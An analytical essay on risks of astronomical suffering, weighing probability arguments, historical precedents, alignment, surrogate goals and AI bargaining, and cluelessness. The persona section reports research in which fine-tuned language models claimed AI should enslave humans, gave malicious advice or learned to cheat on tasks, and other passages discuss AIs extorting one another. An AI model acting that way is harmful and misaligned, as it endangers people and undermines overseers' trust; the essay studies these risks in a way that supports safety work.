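If ten routes to astronomical suffering each have a 1 per cent chance and are fully correlated, so that either all of them happen or none does, the chance of at least one is only 1 per cent. The true figure probably lies between this and the figure for independent routes, because many routes share some conditions. Suppose all ten require computer minds that can suffer and rulers, human or artificial, who fail to protect them, and there is a 20 per cent chance of both. If each route then has an independent 5 per cent chance, its overall chance is still 1 per cent, and the chance of at least one is 0.2 × (1 − 0.95^10), or about 8 per cent. But if the shared conditions have only a 2 per cent chance,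 and each route then has an independent 50 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is just under 2 per cent. The total cannot exceed the probability of the conditions that all the routes need, however many routes there are.

The figure of 1 per cent per route also needs defending, because each route depends on a chain of conditions. If a route has five links, and each has a 40 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole chain has a chance of 0.4^5, or about 1 per cent. At 20 per cent per link, the chain has a chance of about 0.03 per cent, and the total for ten independent chains falls by a factor of about thirty, from nearly 10 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Few people could say with confidence whether 20 or 40 per cent is the better guess for a link such as "suffering is useful to a superintelligence". The disjunction argument is a good reason not to dismiss s-risks because each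 story about them sounds unlikely, but it cannot show that they are likely.

### The evidence from history

History provides evidence that does not depend on guesses about AI. Evolution filled the world with suffering animals without anyone intending it. Advances in seafaring made the transatlantic slave trade possible, and ships carried close to 12 million Africans into slavery. Industrial methods led to factory farming, which now kills tens of billions of land animals a year. Baumann (2017) concludes that technological capacity and indifference are enough to cause suffering on an enormous scale.

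These cases show that vast suffering does not require malice, which removes one reason for thinking s-risks almost impossible. They are weaker evidence of how probable s-risks are, because people who worry about s-risks picked them for having gone badly, and technology has also prevented a great deal of suffering. Factory farming itself also falls short of an s-risk by Baumann's standard, which requires suffering several orders of magnitude greater than today's.

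Sotala and Gloor also discuss several reasons to expect the future to be better than the past. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a civilisation that could settle space on a massive scale could probably also make its members' lives worth living. Sotala and Gloor answer that people do not always use the abilities they have. They cite estimates that 795 million people went hungry while a third of all food went to waste. Bostrom later described how competition might eliminate everything worth caring about. In one of his scenarios, most minds are uploads that work constantly, and anxious or unhappy ones are more productive. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be generally happy, but his argument works only if what is profitable is also pleasant.

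West gives another reply in a 2017 essay, arguing that people are "not evil, just lazy". If growing meat from cells became cheaper than factory farming, people would abandon factory farming out of the same laziness that now sustains it. Machines have already reduced the demand for forced labour in this way. The argument is strong for suffering that is only a by-product of making something else, but much weaker when a sentient mind is part of what people want. A game player who wants opponents that really feel fear will not accept unconscious ones, however cheap they are. West concedes that efficiency could still lead to game worlds full of sentient characters.

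Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that future civilisations might build hardware designed to produce as much pleasure, or as much pain, as possible per unit of energy. He reasoned that if pleasure and pain take the same energy to produce, and slightly more people want to create pleasure, total happiness could exceed total suffering.

This makes net suffering less likely, but not astronomical suffering. A civilisation that could support 10^35 minds might devote 1 per cent of its capacity to bliss, which would give 10^33 blissful minds. If it devoted one ten-thousandth as much to agony, 10^29 minds would suffer terribly, more than ten billion billion times the number of people alive today. Sotala and Gloor add that the possibility of hardware that could support so many minds makes astronomical suffering more likely, since an extortionist could use it to threaten anyone who cares about suffering.

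Knutsson (2017) disputes the premise that pleasure and pain take equal resources to produce. He compares it to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient when neither has a defined unit. Even if pleasure and pain took the same energy to produce, hardware that produces pain might be easier to build. His objection about units also applies to pessimists, because if quantities of pleasure and pain cannot be compared, nobody can say that suffering will outweigh happiness. Claims about astronomical suffering avoid this problem because they only require comparing amounts of suffering.

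### Pascal's wager and numerical estimates

Daniel distinguishes concern about s-risks from Pascal's wager, the argument that people should obey religious commands because hell, however improbable, is too terrible to risk. He argues that concern about s-risks draws on scientific theories and general knowledge of how the world works, whereas Pascal relied on one arbitrarily chosen collection of ancient books and had no good grounds for thinking its hell more probable than any other.

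Daniel is right that the two cases differ. But that is a reason to take the risk seriously, which doesn't make it probable, and Daniel claimed only that this kind of reasoning could in principle show that the risk is not negligible. An outcome that requires five steps, each with a 20 per cent chance, is unlikely but not Pascalian. If each step had a 1 per cent chance, the outcome would have a chance of one in ten billion, and the objection would succeed.

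No well-founded estimate of the probability of s-risks exists. The figure of 0.001 that Rozas attributes to Baumann is a lower bound, and DiGiovanni gives only a ranking. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Sotala said that it was impossible to give a probability and that he knew of no analysis comparing the causes of s-risks with those of extinction. He mentioned that the risk researcher Seth Baum had studied nuclear war and AI catastrophes using fault trees, which break a disaster down into the failures that could lead to it. A fault tree for s-risks would at least show which links people disagree about.

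Most of the scenarios depend on artificial sentience. Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024) report in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* that experts disagree about whether conscious AI is possible, how likely it is and how soon it might arrive. Some think a mind can run on any suitable material, while others think only living things can be conscious. Fernandez and colleagues consider four combinations of whether future AI will be conscious and whether society will believe it is. They judge the worst to be the one in which AI is conscious but society thinks it is not. Daniel similarly worried that the first sentient programs might be unable to use language, so people could make them suffer without noticing.

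These s-risks would therefore require both that artificial sentience arises and that those in power overlook it or do not care. Someone who gives artificial sentience a 50 per cent chance, and neglect a 40 per cent chance if sentience arises, should give the two together a 20 per cent chance. A sceptic who gives sentience only a 5 per cent chance, and agrees about neglect, should say 2 per cent. That is the sceptic's upper limit for the probability of an s-risk from neglected computer minds, however many scenarios involve worker programs or simulations. The limit does not apply to s-risks involving wild animals on other planets or human victims.

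## Whether s-risks can be reduced

However likely s-risks are, working on them is worthwhile only if it can reduce them. Althaus and Gloor argue in their Center on Long-Term Risk article that it can, and that this may be easier than bringing about a very good future. They compare creating vast happiness without also causing vast suffering to hitting a bull's-eye, because it takes a great deal of control over events. Avoiding whole classes of terrible outcomes should take less. DiGiovanni adds that a utopia needs many things to go right together, whereas a massive increase in suffering may have relatively simple causes and so be easier to prevent.

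But if an outcome is easy to avoid, most possible futures would avoid it anyway, so there may be little probability left to remove. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10 per cent and the chance of a future consisting mostly of misery is 0.5 per cent. A project that cuts the first by a tenth removes one percentage point. A project that cuts the second by half removes only a quarter of a point, though it is five times as effective in proportion. The second project does more good only if preventing a future of misery is worth over four times as much as preventing extinction, which depends on how a person weighs suffering against happiness.

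Cost also matters. If the second project cost a tenth as much, it would remove two and a half times as much probability for the same money. Althaus and Gloor expect to find such cost-effective projects because so few people work on s-risks. DiGiovanni is more cautious because people with other aims may already be doing some of the most useful work. AI developers might also solve a problem that looks neglected without help.

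### Why alignment may not be enough

In 2017, Sotala and Gloor recommended general work on AI alignment, because most people oppose vast suffering and an AI that shared their values should avoid causing it and might stop others from doing so. DiGiovanni is less confident, because alignment could give a sadist control of a powerful AI, and an AI with ordinary human values might neglect digital minds or spread sentient life without relieving the suffering in it. Alignment is therefore not sufficient to prevent s-risks. It may also be unnecessary, since an AI could ignore human wishes and still have no reason to create suffering. DiGiovanni suggests that developers might avert much of the danger by influencing a few broad features of an AI, such as how it handles conflict, without solving the whole alignment problem.

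Partial success could even make things worse, since a single error might lead an almost aligned AI to pursue suffering. The invented figures below illustrate how extra alignment work could backfire, under the simplifying assumption that a fully aligned AI is safe.

| Type of AI | Chance that it causes an s-risk | Probability without extra work | Probability with extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien goals | 2% | 50% | 40% |
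| Almost aligned | 10% | 5% | 8% |
| Fully aligned | 0% | 45% | 52% |
| **Total chance of an s-risk** | | **1.5%** | **1.6%** |

The extra alignment work makes full alignment more likely, but also slightly raises the chance of an s-risk. If it had raised the chance of an almost aligned AI to only 6 per cent, the total chance of an s-risk would have fallen to 1.4 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, and DiGiovanni concludes only that alignment work is unlikely to be a robust way to reduce s-risks.

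### Fallback goals and separation

Sotala and Gloor also proposed fail-safes, which would limit the damage if people lost control of an AI. One is a fallback goal, a simple and unambitious aim that takes over if the AI's main goal fails certain safety checks. Its designers would need to find checks that people with different values could accept, and to make sure the AI switched goals in the right circumstances.

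If an AI's fallback goal were to reduce suffering, other powerful AIs could extort it by threatening to create suffering minds, though that goal seems a natural choice.

Sotala and Gloor also describe a suggestion by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky to keep AI designs far away from any that would produce hellish outcomes. If an AI contains a full description of human values, V, and tries to maximise it, a small error could make it maximise −V instead. Yudkowsky suggested never giving an AI the full description, so that it "just doesn't contain the information needed" to work out which outcomes people would find worse than death. After such an error, an AI whose only goal was to manufacture a vaccine would try to prevent its manufacture, which would be harmful but not hellish. A rival would also have less to threaten such an AI with.

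The drawback is that an AI without a full description of human values can't be told to build the best possible future. Large language models also make the idea harder to apply, because they learn from human writing and so already contain a lot of information about what people value and dread. Developers could try to keep this knowledge out of a model's goals, but that would be a weaker form of separation.

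### Safe Pareto improvements

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists two main agendas in 2026, one on bargaining between AIs and one on the personalities of language models. The first concerns safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced. An SPI is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party better off, whatever their original strategies. The center's April 2026 agenda describes the basic method as reducing the harm conflict would do while committing to bargain as if that harm were unchanged.

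Two AIs could limit the damage from a conflict by committing in advance to replace any war with a simulated one. For example, A and B might both want the same 100 units of resources. If they fail to agree, they fight a war that destroys 70 units and leaves 30 for the winner. With a 60 per cent chance of winning, A expects 0.6 × 30, or 18 units, from a war, and B expects 0.4 × 30, or 12. If the simulated war has the same odds but uses up only 2 units, A expects 0.6 × 98, or 58.8 units, and B expects 39.2. With the commitment, both do much better if negotiations fail and lose nothing if negotiations succeed. They don't have to agree on what a fair division would be. This would help with s-risks only if the simulation contained no soldiers detailed enough to suffer.

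Surrogate goals, which Baumann proposed in 2018, apply the same method to extortion. Designers give an AI a new aversion to something harmless, such as a pattern of dots, and make it slightly stronger than the AI's aversion to what an extortionist would otherwise threaten. An extortionist then has more to gain by threatening to create the dots. If the AI refuses to give in and the extortionist carries out the threat, the result is a pattern of dots rather than mass suffering. The AI must give in to the new threats exactly as often as it would have given in to the old ones, or one side will have a reason to reject the arrangement.

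The agenda lists three obstacles to getting AIs to agree. First, a party may demand more once conflict does less damage. In the example, A might have accepted an even split to avoid war, since 50 units is far better than 18. With the simulation available, A may prefer to refuse and expect 58.8, which leaves B with 39.2 instead of 50. B should join only if A's demands stay the same as they would have been if B had not joined. Second, AIs that reject SPIs may bargain harder against those that accept them. Third, the parties may want different SPIs. A might insist on the simulated war while B holds out for a coin toss, which would recreate the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé proved in 2024 that agents would each choose to join under certain conditions. They assume, among other things, that agents commit independently and can verify how each other's commitments would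 have responded to different commitments.

People or early AIs might also rule out SPIs by accident. In one example from the agenda, developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, which sounds prudent. If a war between AIs then killed all humans, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal because nobody would be left to approve it. Making an exception for this case would have little downside.

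The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), and to persuade AI companies to keep the option open. It expects AIs to use SPIs by default, but is not overwhelmingly confident of this, and its work can help only in cases where they otherwise wouldn't. If the default chance were 90 per cent, even perfect success would add only ten percentage points. The Center also warns that training could backfire by making models put off commitments that would have supported SPIs. According to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), "very limited capacity" was holding the work back, and a four-week course that August was meant to attract more people to it.

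### Malicious personas in language models

SPIs are of little use against an AI that wants others to suffer. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda*, Niels Warncke examines traits such as sadism, spite and a desire to punish. He treats a persona as a set of traits that tend to occur together in the text a model learns from, so training that reinforces one trait may bring out the others.

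Jan Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The models then behaved badly on questions unrelated to programming, for instance by claiming that AI should enslave humans or by giving malicious advice. Their 2026 paper in *Nature* reports misaligned answers in as many as 50 per cent of cases and calls the effect emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to matter. In another experiment on the Center on Long-Term Risk's list, GPT-4.1 was trained only to express unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture, and it gave misaligned answers 15.9 per cent of the time.

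Daniel Tan and colleagues developed a countermeasure in 2025 called inoculation prompting. They add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait during training, then remove the instruction afterwards. In a simple test, they trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English but still used capitals, probably because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training changed the model's general behaviour less. The technique also reduced emergent misalignment. Later work by Anthropic, cited in the *Center on Long Term Risk annual review and fundraiser 2025*, found that it prevented misalignment that arises when models learn to cheat on tasks. But researchers at the Center found in 2026 that prompts resembling the training instruction could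 still bring the unwanted trait back. They reduced the problem by training on some safe examples without the instruction.

This is the most concrete evidence in the field, but its connection to s-risks is indirect. The experiments show that developers can accidentally create a model that seems malicious, but not that the model would keep those traits when it had the power to act on them. The affected models were also inconsistent and sometimes behaved well, and endorsing the enslavement of humanity is different from wanting anyone to suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk has studied a more relevant question, whether training models on zero-sum games makes them spiteful, but had not published the results by its 2025 review. Warncke concedes that "no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely", and justifies the research as useful in many scenarios. The Center's *A Case for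 Model Persona Research* also argues that preventing malicious personas probably reduces existential risk as well as s-risk, so the work may be worthwhile even if s-risks are remote.

### Values, politics and malevolent leaders

Baumann favours broader measures that don't depend on predicting how an s-risk would come about. One is to widen people's concern to all sentient beings, including animals and possible digital minds. An s-risk can happen only if those with most of the power aren't motivated enough to prevent it, so a change in values could help in almost every scenario. DiGiovanni would also argue against the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer even when their suffering achieves nothing else.

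Efforts to change people's values could backfire. People who came to value digital minds or wild animals might create more of them, and some would have miserable lives. An almost aligned AI that had learned to care about more kinds of beings could also harm more kinds of beings. Campaigning for suffering-focused ethics may provoke others to promote opposing values, so DiGiovanni recommends encouraging reflection that people with different values would welcome.

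Baumann has also studied political reforms, such as reducing polarisation, that would make it easier to reach compromises protecting powerless beings. International cooperation could slow the race to build advanced AI, in which developers might neglect safeguards against unlikely disasters. Many people already work on these problems for other reasons. This makes the measures safer choices, but it also means one more person working on them out of concern about s-risks will probably make less difference.

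A third aim is to keep malevolent people from power. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) focuses on sadists and people with related traits. Stable democracies may make it harder for such people to take control. DiGiovanni suggests that AI companies could also strengthen their internal checks and balances and protect their systems from theft. These measures don't depend on a theory of how a superintelligence would behave, and most people would support them even if they had never heard of s-risks.

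### Cluelessness and backfire

All these measures face the problem of cluelessness, the inability to say even roughly whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a choice between two charities. One provides malaria nets for children, and the other grants wishes to critically ill children. In the example, saving a life is worth 10 units and granting a wish is worth 1. But saving lives also affects population growth, which might enrich future generations or exhaust their resources. The future is worth −100 if resources run out and +50 if they don't.

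If a donor grants the wish, the chance of running out is 30 per cent, so the total expected value is

1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6

If the donor buys nets, the evidence supports any probability p between 30 and 80 per cent, and the expected value is

10 − 100p + 50(1 − p) = 60 − 150p

This ranges from 15 down to −60. The nets are better at some reasonable probabilities and the wish is better at others, so the donor cannot rank them. The result depends on how wide the range of probabilities is. If the evidence ruled out any p of 36 per cent or more, the nets would always be better.

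Kollin and colleagues propose to "bracket", or set aside, the effects about which a person is clueless, and to decide on the rest. In the example, this leaves the donor comparing a life saved with a wish granted, so the donor should buy the nets. They conclude that bracketing favours near-term causes over long-term ones. This reasoning counts heavily against work on s-risks. Nearly all the hoped-for benefits of research on AI bargaining lie in the far future, and setting them aside leaves little to compare with the children the same money could protect from malaria. The conclusion is notable because three of the four authors list the Center on Long-Term Risk as their affiliation, and one of them, DiGiovanni, leads its work on SPIs.

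One problem with bracketing is that it can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Kollin and colleagues reply that a version for sequences of choices avoids the worst results. But rejecting bracketing would not restore the case for work on s-risks, because a clueless person would still have no reason to think that the work does more good than harm. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that people can't even conceive of many of the relevant futures, and so can't compare the overall consequences of different strategies.

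DiGiovanni offered a partial reply in his earlier guide to s-risks. If the world could soon enter a lasting state, such as permanent rule by a particular AI, people need only predict what makes a bad state more likely than a better one, not everything that happens afterwards. This shortens the forecast, but people must still judge which lasting states are more prone to s-risks.

Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report on a competition that drew 76 essays against the cluelessness argument. The judges, who included Clifton and DiGiovanni, awarded prizes but withheld the largest, worth up to $50,000, because the essays had not significantly changed their minds. One prize-winner, Magnus Vinding, proposed treating the case for an action as a matter of degree. His formula takes the difference between the midpoints of two actions' ranges of expected value and divides it by the sum of the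 ranges' half-widths. In the charity example, the midpoints are −22.5 for the nets and 6 for the wish, and the half-widths are 37.5 and 0, so the formula favours the wish by 28.5/37.5, or 0.76. If p ran from 10 to 50 per cent instead, it would favour the nets by 9/30, or 0.3. The formula can thus rank actions that the cluelessness argument leaves unranked, but the ranking depends on the ends of the range, which Clifton considers too vague to use.

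The Center has looked for measures that seem positive despite deep uncertainty. DiGiovanni, in *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (2025), sets two requirements. The change a measure aims at must be good, and the measure must bring it about without causing other changes that outweigh it. He doubts that favouring human settlement of space over settlement by a misaligned AI meets the first requirement, because the two could differ in so many ways. Work on AI safety might fail the second by making companies complacent. The Center's 2025 review mentions research into when efforts to promote SPIs might undermine them, though much of the Center's work on robustness is not public.

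SPIs might not meet the first requirement. They benefit every party to the bargain, but the definition does not cover anyone else. In the dispute between A and B, a real war would leave the winner with 30 units of resources, and a simulated one would leave 98. If the winner then created workers who suffer, it would have more than three times the resources to do so after a simulated war. The SPI would then reduce total suffering only if the real war would have caused more suffering than the extra workers would experience.
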